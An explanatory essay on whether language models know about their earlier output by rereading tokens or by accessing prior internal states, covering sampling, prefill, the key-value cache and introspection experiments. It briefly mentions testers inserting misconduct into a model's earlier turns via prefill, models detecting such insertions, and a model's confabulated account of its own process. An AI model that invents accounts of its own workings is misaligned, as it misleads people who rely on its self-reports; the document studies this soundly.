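# Reading one's own generated tokens versus accessing prior internal states in language models

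## How a model's output becomes its input

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time, adding each piece to the input from which it computes the next. When a user asks a chatbot about its earlier answer, the input therefore contains that answer in the same form as the question. If the chatbot then correctly says that it had been unsure of a date, it may be relying on rereading the answer, which anyone with a copy of the conversation could do. It may also be relying on the numbers the network computed while producing the answer, which the conversation does not show. Several groups of researchers have run experiments to distinguish these two sources.

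Tokens are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is written P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of the token in place i given all the tokens before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

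The program that runs the model turns these probabilities into text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random in proportion to them. The operator can usually set a temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the four probabilities above become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, so the program draws the most probable token more often. By convention, at T = 0 it always picks the most probable token.

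Suppose the draw yields "all". The program appends it to the input, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all". "The" now has a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" from the original opening is the product of the two probabilities, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Only the sampled token is added to the text. The text does not show that "the" had a probability of 0.33 at the first step, and a reader of the finished line cannot tell whether "all" was almost certain or only slightly more probable than another token.

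### Turns in a conversation

The model behind a chatbot receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and whose turn it is. The usual roles are the user, the assistant (the role in which the model answers) and the system, whose turn holds the developer's standing instructions. Jurafsky and Martin explain that when a user asks for the capital of France, the input starts with those instructions, and the question comes after a user marker.

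Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available models, describes a chat in its programmers' guide *Chat templates* as "still just a sequence of tokens". The markers that separate turns can differ even between two chat models built from the same underlying network, and using the wrong marker makes performance much worse. If the programmer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

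So the assistant's turn is a marked stretch of text, and whoever supplies the text can write it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* documents this for Claude, the company's family of models. By default, the service treats each request as new, so the developer's program has to send the whole history every time, including Claude's earlier replies. Those replies reach the model from outside, just as the user's messages do, and the developer can include replies that Claude didn't write.

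A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Anthropic uses the word only for a final assistant message that the model has to continue. In the company's example, a user asks a multiple-choice question, the developer starts the reply with "The answer is (", and Claude supplies the letter "C". Hugging Face's software does the same for open models by removing the tokens that would close the last message, so that the model continues it. Researchers often use the word more widely. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also count earlier assistant messages that someone has inserted or edited, and note that safety studies often depend on such insertions. For example, a tester may insert misconduct into a model's previous turns to see whether the model will continue it.

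Companies have begun to restrict their customers' control over a model's input. Claude models after the 4.5 generation reject a prefill in the last message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request to the newest ones also fails if it sends back a block of the model's reasoning after the developer has changed anything before that block, unless the developer agrees to have the reasoning dropped. These rules apply to outside customers, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machines still controls every token of its input.

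Many current models produce reasoning before an answer, and this reasoning is also text, sampled token by token. It feeds into the answer through the same loop even when the company hides it from the user, so a complete transcript includes it.

### What happens inside the network

Between the input tokens and the probabilities lies the network, in nearly all current models a transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80), and each layer adds something to it. Writing x for the vector at token t after layer l, one can put the step as

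x(t, l) = x(t, l − 1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l).

Here a is the contribution of attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is that of a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Researchers call the running sum x the residual stream. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), based on Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, describe attention as moving information from one token's stream into another's. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

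Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each token and each layer. They change with the prompt, while the weights are set in training and stay fixed when the model is in use. Anthropic (2025) describes billions of computations behind each word that Claude writes. All this work adds only one token to the text, but later tokens can use some of the rest through the key-value cache, which stores numbers from earlier tokens for attention to draw on.

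Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on a huge body of existing text. Developers then post-train it on conversations, using example answers and rewards for its own good answers, so that it responds in the character of a helpful assistant.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, stress that a model's predictions during pretraining do not affect what it reads next. If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and the document continues with "the", its next input contains "the", as it would have whatever the model had predicted. Since none of the text is its own, the model has no reason to learn to tell its own text apart. Post-training typically trains the model only on the assistant's turns, and often selects answers by how well they do a task or please a human judge. G. and Lindsey suggest that this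 could make it useful for a model to recognise when it is reading its own output.

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A language model's policy is its set of next-token probabilities in a given context. Text is on-policy if the model sampled it in the present context and off-policy if it came from any other source, such as a user, another model or a different conversation with the same model.

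Tokens carry no label of their origin. If a model samples an unlikely word, and on another occasion a person inserts the same word after exactly the same text, the two inputs are identical and the network computes the same activations from them, apart from rounding. On-policy and off-policy text differ in likelihood. A model's own output consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned a fair probability, while inserted text often does not.

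### One word and two possible sources

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes an experiment in which he writes the model's reply himself. The user's turn gives a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and asks the model what word comes to mind when it reads it. Lindsey fills in the assistant's turn with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

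The model could have reached this answer by inference from text, meaning that it learned about itself by rereading the exchange. A crooked painting doesn't suggest bread, so a person reading the transcript for the first time would also find the word odd. The word would not seem odd to that person with another sentence on the list, "Fresh bread was baking in the oven." A model that rereads may do somewhat better than a stranger because it can work out again what it would have answered, but it still starts from the visible text.

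The other possible source is the model's earlier prediction of its answer. By the end of the user's turn, the network has computed probabilities for the first word of the answer, and the activations at that point hold information about which words were most likely. Lindsey calls this stored prediction an "intention", in quotation marks. If the model can use this prediction when processing later tokens, it could compare "bread" with the prediction and detect a mismatch. It would then be accessing earlier states, which means using activations from earlier tokens to get information that an outside reader couldn't get from the visible text. Lindsey notes that the two routes are the ends of a range, because attention can pick up information from any stage between the raw words and the finished prediction.

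The routes usually lead to the same verdict, since the prediction depends on the text. They lead to different verdicts when an inserted word fits the sentence well but the model had given it a low probability. Suppose that after the sentence about the oven, a model had put nearly all its probability on "warmth", and someone then inserted "bread". Nothing in the transcript would look suspicious, but a model with access to its earlier prediction would have some reason to suspect the insertion.

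This difference affects how much evidence a model's statements about itself provide. People who check AI systems would like to ask a model why it gave an answer, or whether it came close to giving another. If the reply comes from rereading, it may save the questioner time, but it rests on evidence already in the transcript. Only a reply that depends on the earlier activations could add to that evidence, for example by revealing the rival word that had a probability of 0.33 but was not chosen. Lindsey therefore counts a report as introspection only if the internal state influences it without passing through the model's sampled output. There does seem to be something to report, since Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found internal reasoning and reactions that never appeared in what the models wrote.

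A model could answer correctly about "bread" by drawing on its earlier internal states or by reading the text, so a correct answer does not show whether its statements about itself draw on those states. To find out, an experimenter has to change one source and hold the other fixed. Lindsey altered the activations that came before the inserted word while keeping every token the same, and Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often. Other explanations for results of this type have not been ruled out, and Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, calls the findings from a year of work with altered activations "fairly messy".

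## What earlier computation remains available to a transformer

When a transformer processes a new token, it uses attention to draw on numbers computed for earlier tokens. For this reason, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues call the belief that models have "no persistent state between tokens" a common misconception. On the forum LessWrong, for example, chamba describes a model that runs once for each token, with its intermediate states "completely wiped" before the next run. If only the sampled token passed from one step to the next, a model could learn about its earlier work only by rereading its own text.

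### Queries, keys and values

In each layer, the network multiplies the vector at every token by three matrices of weights, Q, K and V. The results are the token's query, key and value. In the informal terms of *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query describes the information to look for, the key describes what the token offers, and the value is the content it contributes. Writing x(t, l − 1) for the vector at token t as it enters layer l, and leaving out a step that first rescales this vector, one gets

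q(t) = Q x(t, l − 1), k(t) = K x(t, l − 1), v(t) = V x(t, l − 1).

The network then compares the query at token t with the key of every token up to and including t. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. An exponential function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one:

α(t, j) = exp(q(t)·k(j)/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q(t)·k(i)/√d), with i running from 1 to t.

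The result of attention is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

o(t) = α(t, 1) v(1) + α(t, 2) v(2) + … + α(t, t) v(t).

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the query at the third token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the keys at the first, second and third. The attention weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of the weight goes to a vector that the network computed at the first token, before the third token existed.

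A layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and researchers call each unit a head. Pakniyat (2026), who describes language models in terms of control theory, uses the example of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Its keys and values have 64 entries each. The layer joins the results from all its heads and multiplies them by another matrix to produce the attention term that it adds to the residual stream.

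Attention uses only the current token's query but the keys and values of all the tokens so far. The program that runs the model therefore stores past keys and values in the key-value cache and discards past queries. It also discards the attention weights and the feedforward networks' intermediate results, so chamba is right that much of the work disappears after each token.

The cache is large compared with the text. GPT-2-small adds 12 × 12 × 64 × 2 = 18,432 numbers to it for every token, whereas the token itself, one of 50,257 in the vocabulary, fits into 16 bits. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a large model's cache can take up several gigabytes for long texts. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes models that shrink the cache by sharing keys and values among several heads, or by storing one compressed vector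 per token and reconstructing the keys and values from it. These models still compute a weighted sum over earlier tokens.

The claim that nothing persists is closer to the truth across separate requests than within one. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) states that "no information persists between calls", where a call is one request to the model. The service can recompute the key-value cache from the conversation included in each request. It can also reuse stored keys and values when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) calls this prompt caching and distinguishes it from the key-value cache itself. With prompt caching, keys and values do persist between calls, but reusing them only saves the work of recomputing them.

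### Janus's argument

The writer known as Janus argued in a 2025 post, "How information flows through transformers", that transformers generally have access to their earlier states. Janus describes two channels. The residual stream carries information up through the layers at a single token, and the keys and values carry it from one token to later ones. Information can switch between the two at any layer. To move up n layers and forward m tokens, it can take C(m + n, n) routes, the number of ways to choose which n of the m + n steps go up. For ten layers and ten tokens, there are 184,756 routes. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues summarise the argument in a document they gave to a model in an experiment (*Latent Introspection*, 2026).

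Janus concludes from this that people who say language models "cannot in principle introspect on their prior internal states" are wrong about the architecture. The formula for attention supports this conclusion. In GPT-2-small, the values from a layer's 12 heads have 768 entries in total, as many as the vector the network computes them from, so a later token could in principle receive most of what that vector contained. Models that share or compress their values can pass on less.

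Janus leaves open how much models use these routes, and the number of routes does little to settle the question, because many of them run through attention weights close to zero. Training also rewards a network for storing what helps it predict or produce later text. It may store a likely next word because the word will matter in the next sentence, without storing how confident the prediction was or in what form a later question could retrieve it. As G. and Lindsey pointed out, pretraining also does little to reward a network for tracking which text it wrote.

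### What later tokens cannot reach

Attention in each layer works on the vectors that enter that layer, so all it can use from earlier tokens is what the lower layers computed there. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 80 layers. If it has computed by layer 50 that "the" is a likely next word, layers 51 to 80 can use this information at later tokens. If the information first appears in the output of layer 79, only layer 80 can use it, and little processing remains. The output of layer 80 never becomes a key or a value. The network converts it into probabilities, and information that first appears there can reach later tokens only through the sampled token.

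The cache can contain an earlier and perhaps rougher version of the prediction, but not the final probabilities from which a token was sampled. The sampled token carries far less information than the cache, but it enters at the bottom of the network and passes through every layer. The part of chamba's account that holds up is that a model "can't go back to the previous layer" with a late result unless it writes the result down. chamba suggests that models may work around this limit by keeping their working memory in written reasoning.

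The text also determines the cache, as long as the weights stay fixed and nobody tampers with the activations. Pakniyat expresses this as

X(n + 1) = φ(X(n), w),

where X(n) is the cache after n tokens, w is the next token and φ is a fixed function. Because attention never looks ahead, adding w leaves all the earlier entries as they were. Anyone who has the weights and the text can start at the first token, apply φ repeatedly and arrive at the same cache, apart from rounding. Pakniyat proves that the probabilities computed from the cache match those from processing the entire text again.

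Companies rely on this when they move a conversation from one server to another. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that they usually rebuild the cache from the transcript because storing and transferring it would cost more. The new server runs essentially the same computation as the old one, except that it reads the model's words from the transcript instead of sampling them. The rebuilt cache also contains any intentions about upcoming words that were in the original, and these influence what the model writes next.

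The network does more than reread the text, because its later layers take the keys and values of earlier tokens as input. The program can save time by storing these numbers instead of recomputing them, but vgel and colleagues note that the two cases are identical for the model. The transcript doesn't show the keys and values, and a reader without the weights cannot work them out.

The objection does weaken some claims of privileged access, meaning a way of knowing about a system's states that the system has and an outsider with similar means lacks. A second copy of the same model, given the same transcript, will have the same cache. The cache therefore cannot give a model an advantage over its own copy, although it might give the model an advantage over a different model of equal ability.

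The transformer also keeps no record of the random draw that picked a token. The function φ receives the token w but no information about where w came from, and the random number never enters the cache. The states before the token are the same whether the program samples the token or a person inserts it, because the network has already computed them.

If the sampling program picks a word in one conversation and a person types the same word in an otherwise identical one, the model will give the same probability to "I wrote that" in both, so it cannot tell the two cases apart.

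### Judging an insertion by its fit

A model can still do better than chance over many trials, because people who insert text tend to choose different words from those the model would have sampled. If no one has tampered with the inside of the network, this difference is the only evidence available. To detect an insertion, the model has to compare how likely it would have been to write the text with how likely another source would have been to write it. If the user mentions having edited a reply, that remark is also part of the text and changes the odds as any other clue would.

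Bayes' rule gives the best verdict that such evidence allows. Let p be the probability that the model would have sampled a certain word at that point, and r the probability that the other source would have inserted it. If sampling and insertion are equally likely beforehand, then

P(inserted | word) = r / (r + p).

In a constructed example, someone inserts words at random from a list of 1,000, so r is 0.001 for each word. If the model gave a word a probability of 0.30, the chance that the word was inserted is 0.001/0.301, or about 0.3%. If the model gave it a probability of 0.00001, the chance is 99%. A random word that fits the context badly is therefore easy to detect, but one that happens to fit will nearly always pass as the model's own.

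Insertions are harder to detect when the other source writes much as the model does. If that source gives a word a probability of 0.25 and the model gives it 0.30, the probability of an insertion is 45%, close to chance. Longer passages provide more evidence because the ratios r/p of successive tokens multiply. If each of ten tokens is twice as likely under the other source, the odds in favour of an insertion reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Even if each token is only 1.1 times as likely, 73 of them give odds of more than 1,000 to 1. In real text, some tokens are more likely under one source and some under the other, so the odds usually grow more slowly than they would if every token were as informative as the strongest ones.

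Suppose an experimenter samples two answers from the same model in the same context and replaces the first with the second. Then p equals r for every token, and no test based on the text can beat chance, regardless of the text's length.

The result also depends on how common insertions are. Even prior odds suit an experiment that inserts text in half of its trials. If only one word in a hundred were an insertion, the chance that the word with a probability of 0.00001 was inserted would be about 50% instead of 99%.

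The sampling program's settings also matter, because p has to be the probability that the program would have drawn the word. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, gives a default of 0.99 for the top_p setting on recent Claude models. This means the program draws only from the most probable tokens that together account for 99% of the total probability. A word with a probability of 0.00001 will usually fall outside that group, so if it appears in the text, somebody almost certainly inserted it. But the model's input does not normally include these settings, so the model cannot fully account for them.

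### Recomputing a prediction or looking it up

Bayes' rule doesn't specify how a network would obtain p. In Lindsey's example of "bread" as an answer to the crooked painting, the network might recompute from the text how likely such an answer was when the user asks about the word, much as it would with a transcript of someone else's conversation.

The network might instead look up its earlier prediction, if attention can retrieve a version of it from the cache. It might make the comparison with "bread" as soon as it processes that word. The cache could then also hold the result, for example as a signal of surprise that the network can use when processing later tokens.

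The model's answers to ordinary text cannot show which of these happened, because both methods lead it to disown a word that fits badly. Recomputing the prediction may be about as accurate as looking it up, since the same weights can produce much the same prediction a second time. Changing the sentence about the painting does not help, because it changes both the text and the cached prediction. A researcher could train a separate program to find the prediction in the activations, but this would show only that the prediction is available, not that the network uses it when it answers the question.

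An experimenter therefore has to intervene on the activations so that the cache no longer matches the text. For example, the experimenter could change the stored prediction to favour "bread" while leaving every token as it is. The model should then accept "bread" as its own if it looks up the prediction, but still call the word an accident if it recomputes the fit from the sentence. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 changed its verdict after an intervention of this kind, which is evidence for lookup. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise alter the activations behind a fixed exchange before asking the model about it.

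In practice it is difficult to change only the stored prediction. Recomputation also depends on activations at earlier tokens, because layers above the first take activations as input rather than the words themselves. An intervention might make the sentence about the painting resemble one that mentions bread. A network that recomputed the fit would then also compute that "bread" fits, and its verdict would change in the same way. What the result can show therefore depends on which tokens and layers the experimenter alters, and how specifically.

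### Hidden reasoning from earlier turns

A program can rebuild the cache only while it has all the text the cache came from. Every model has a maximum input length (1,024 tokens for GPT-2-small), and when a conversation exceeds it, the oldest tokens drop out. Reasoning models can lose text long before that, because some services remove the reasoning from earlier turns.

Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI keep reasoning from earlier turns in their input by default. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus models since 4.5, Sonnet models since 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. Older Claude models keep it only until the current turn ends. When the user sends the next message, the service removes the reasoning and processes the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there". According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 models include whatever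 earlier reasoning is available by default, while its older models leave it out. Developers can choose between the two on models that support both.

Even the newer models can lose earlier reasoning mid-conversation. Anthropic drops it when a developer switches to a Claude model that cannot read the previous model's reasoning. For some models, Anthropic also drops it when the conversation moves to an unconnected account. OpenAI drops it when the developer switches to a different family of models. The visible messages remain in all these cases.

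When a service drops the reasoning from the conversation, the activations at the visible answer also change, because the network now computes them without the reasoning in its input. Nobody can recover the original activations from the remaining conversation, since it lacks part of the text that determined them.

A model that judges whether it wrote an answer by how probable it finds the text could wrongly conclude that its own correct answer was inserted if the service has removed the reasoning behind it. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and Claude works through Euclid's algorithm before answering 21. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "21" a probability of 0.99 after this reasoning and 0.05 without it, and that a person inserting an answer would write "21" with a probability of 0.9. If the answer was equally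 likely beforehand to be inserted or the model's own, the probability that it was inserted is 48% with the reasoning and 95% without it.

If the service keeps the reasoning, the person questioning the model may misjudge how it knows about its earlier work. Anthropic never gives users Claude's raw reasoning. They receive at most a summary written by a different model, and many recent Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. Claude, however, receives its full reasoning as input in the next turn. If it then correctly says that it had considered another answer, a user who has seen only the visible messages might conclude that it can access its earlier activations, when it could simply have read about that answer in its reasoning.

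## Self-knowledge that comes from reading one's own output

A model that rereads its earlier output may say something true about itself, but researchers disagree about whether to call this introspection. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about people. Some think people have direct access to their own minds that nobody else has. Others think people work out their own states roughly as they work out other people's, from what they say and do. A definition of introspection for language models can follow either view, and whether rereading counts depends on which one it follows.

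### A model that estimates its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, side with the second view. They count a model's statement about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the statement. This process may run through text the model has written.

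Comșa and Shanahan apply a definition of introspection to two exchanges with Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then an account of its creative process, in which it had jotted down words, pictured the animals on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times". The model cannot read aloud, and they conclude that it was imitating the way people talk about writing, so they do not count the account as introspection.

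In the second exchange, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 about its sampling temperature. When asked directly, the model usually denied having one. They then told it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains for love, remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the reasoning that led to the answer. They chose the examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure how often the model judges its temperature correctly.

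The temperature could have affected the answer only through the generated text, because the sampling program applies it after the last layer. It affects the key-value cache only through the tokens it helps to select. Even a model with perfect access to its earlier activations would have to estimate the temperature from the tokens the program drew.

A model that can retrieve or recompute its own probabilities could still estimate its temperature better than a different model, which might misjudge how unusual a word was. In the textbook example, the program draws "that" after "So long and thanks for" about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 15% of the time at a temperature of 2. Seeing "that" therefore supports the higher temperature nearly eight times as strongly as the lower one.

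### What an outsider could do as well

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, and the person correctly says they have a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the answer, but the person hasn't introspected, since anyone else could have read the thermometer. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, likewise notes that it is easy to invent causal processes that should not count as introspection.

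Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. They define introspection as a process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process "with equal or lower computational cost available to a third party" who has no special knowledge of the situation. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with the weights could recompute all the activations. A model can still qualify if it uses little computation to report what an outsider could learn only through a computationally intensive analysis of its activations.

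Researchers tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge their own sampling temperature. Each model was asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and then had to judge whether its temperature was high or low. The researchers ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for 567 responses per model. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Three of them also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models seem to have judged how odd the sentence was, which depended mostly on what the researchers had asked for.

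For the second experiment, Song and colleagues kept the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They gave each sentence to all four models, along with a description of the original request. No model did better than chance at telling high-temperature sentences from low-temperature ones, whether it read its own sentences or another model's. The models' judgements right after writing a sentence were no more accurate than a different model's judgements from reading it afterwards.

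This gives no sign of privileged access. In the thermometer case, the person and the onlooker both get the answer right, but here neither the writer nor the outsider could tell the sampling temperature from one sentence. Most of these answers would therefore also fail Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires accuracy. The choice of models may have contributed to the errors, since the Gemini models from the original examples were no longer available. Comșa and Shanahan had picked Gemini Pro 1.0 because its output varied more with temperature than its successor's.

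Other tests of privileged access have given mixed results, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In an earlier study by Song's group, however, models' judgements about grammar matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

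Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model in Binder and colleagues' experiment may have succeeded by simulating its response to the hypothetical situation. That would give it an advantage over a different model, and it would involve recomputing a prediction without looking up anything from an earlier step.

Some apparent successes at self-knowledge require only the text. In one earlier experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models. When they derived the labels so that they were no longer related to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

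*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of privileged access. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and the model can use it, but an observer who has only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. The paper applies this definition to an earlier finding that models could change their activations on request, which they could do by writing, for instance, an obviously kind sentence. Aoki and colleagues made four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with a score computed from the activations as the only feedback. The models' control over their activations was then weak and inconsistent.

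### A causal path that avoids the text

Lindsey excludes rereading with a criterion he calls internality, which requires that a state influence the model's description of it without passing through sampled output. His other three criteria are that the description is accurate, that it would change if the state were different, and that it comes from an internal representation of the state rather than from a direct translation of the state into words.

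A correct temperature judgement can satisfy the first two of these criteria, but it fails on internality. Lindsey gives other examples that fail in the same way. A model may notice from its own strange replies that a user has jailbroken it, or got around its safety training. A model that researchers are steering towards some topic may notice after a few sentences that it keeps returning to that topic. Lindsey calls this ability "pseudo-introspective", but also important and useful.

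The LessWrong post *Introspection in LLMs* proposes a stricter criterion that would limit introspection to a single forward pass, which is one run of the network to produce one token. It argues that once tokens feed back into the model, it becomes difficult to tell direct knowledge from inference. A reply objects that this is a problem of measurement and that the limit would rule out too much. For example, it would rule out a prediction that the model retrieves from the key-value cache at a later token, which Lindsey's criterion allows.

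In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova raises a further difficulty about whose state the text reveals. Someone who feels hungry doesn't have to work out who is hungry. But a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then judges from its style whether they had been anxious could judge a stranger's paragraph in the same way. Similarly, when a model has spotted the marks of a high temperature in a text, the question "is it me?" remains open.

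### Noticing a word after writing it

In concept injection, a researcher adds a vector that represents a known concept to a model's activations. To get the vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt asking it to tell him about that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and kept adding the vector while the model replied.

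In one reply, the model first denied detecting anything, then said its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters" and broke off with "wait, that's odd". It then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. By that point the out-of-place word was already in its reply, so any reader of the unfinished reply could have drawn the same conclusion. The injected vector was still active, so an internal signal may have contributed, but the word alone is enough to explain why the model changed its answer.

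Lindsey saw such replies especially when he injected the vector into later layers. This is probably because a late injection leaves few layers to process the odd activations but can still push a word into the output, and the whole network then processes that word at the next step.

A model may not notice the injected word even when it appears in the model's own text. When the vector for "ocean" was injected, the model denied in one reply that it had any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", without remarking on the oddity.

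To distinguish such cases from introspection, Lindsey counts a reply as a success only if the model reports an injection before naming the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

### Breaking off and starting again

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They put 38 practical questions to Llama-3.3-70B and steered it off topic by adding a vector for an unrelated subject at every token it generated. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, called latents. For each latent, the researchers looked for a steering strength at which the model's first attempts would average 30 out of 100 for relevance, as scored by Claude 4.5 Haiku.

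Researchers asked Llama how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. Llama framed its explanation around standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still included a law of optics. Llama restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in fewer than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

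A restart could come from an internal signal that something is wrong with the activations, or from reading the stray text. To tell these apart, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled the same model, unsteered, with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses, so that it had the stray text but no steering vector in its activations. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the prefill, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

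The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to make a good correction harder. The gap in restart rates is less certain, because getting long enough stretches of off-topic text meant leaving out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early.

Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain, because the vector keeps pushing the model off topic. For 447 episodes, the researchers compared the text after the restart with two other steered continuations. Continuations with nothing before them scored 8.7 on average, and those that followed an on-topic passage of the same length as the text after the restart scored 30.4. The model's own text after the restart scored 54.5. Having recent on-topic text to continue accounts for about half of the improvement.

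McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the other half may come from the wording of the correction, internal mechanisms, or both. The wording could guide the model better than a general on-topic passage. The choice of episodes may also have widened the gap. If the second attempt had improved in all 447, as the paper's use of "episode" implies, the model's own text had an advantage from the start.

There is some evidence that internal signals take part in the restart. The researchers identified 26 latents by comparing, in text written without steering, answers that matched their questions with answers shuffled among the questions. Setting these latents to zero during steering reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random latents did not reduce it. But a network that reads its own text and compares it with the question would also need signals that distinguish matching answers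 from mismatched ones.

The evidence suggests that the model restarts because it reads its own output, though internal signals may well be part of that reading. It doesn't settle whether the text alone explains how the model stays on topic afterwards. None of the experiments shows that the model used the steering vector as a clue separate from the text.

### People who explain themselves by plausible inference

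Papers on both sides of the dispute cite *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). It reviews experiments in which people reported on their judgements and behaviour, and finds that they often failed to identify what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explaining a response may judge what would plausibly cause it, without consulting any memory of the process. On this account, their explanations are correct when the real cause is also a plausible one.

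Bem and McConnell (1970) studied how people report their earlier opinions. Participants wrote essays against their own opinions under conditions that tend to change the writer's mind. The researchers then asked them what they had thought a week before. A control group remembered correctly, but participants whose opinions had shifted gave the new opinion as the old one, apparently reconstructing their earlier opinion from their present one.

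Gemini's account of writing its poem resembles the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson describe, since it lists what a poet would plausibly have done. A self-report could also combine real detection with guesswork. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models under concept injection can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept.

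Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions are disputed. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review selective and criticises one of their main arguments, that participants lack access because outside observers give much the same explanations as they do. Observers could correctly guess what participants know directly. Similarly, a tie between a model and an outsider in Song and colleagues' comparison fails to show privileged access but does not prove that the model has none. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of a well-known case about people choosing stockings misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about.

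### The value of rereading

A model that rereads its output has an exact record of what it wrote, which people explaining their past behaviour usually lack. This can make its inferences accurate, and it can act on them. When McKenzie and colleagues instructed Llama to stop and get back on track after going off topic, the share of steered responses in which it restarted rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. About half of the restarts improved the answer, with or without the instruction, so the share of all responses that improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could also estimate its uncertainty by writing several answers to a question and checking how much they agree.

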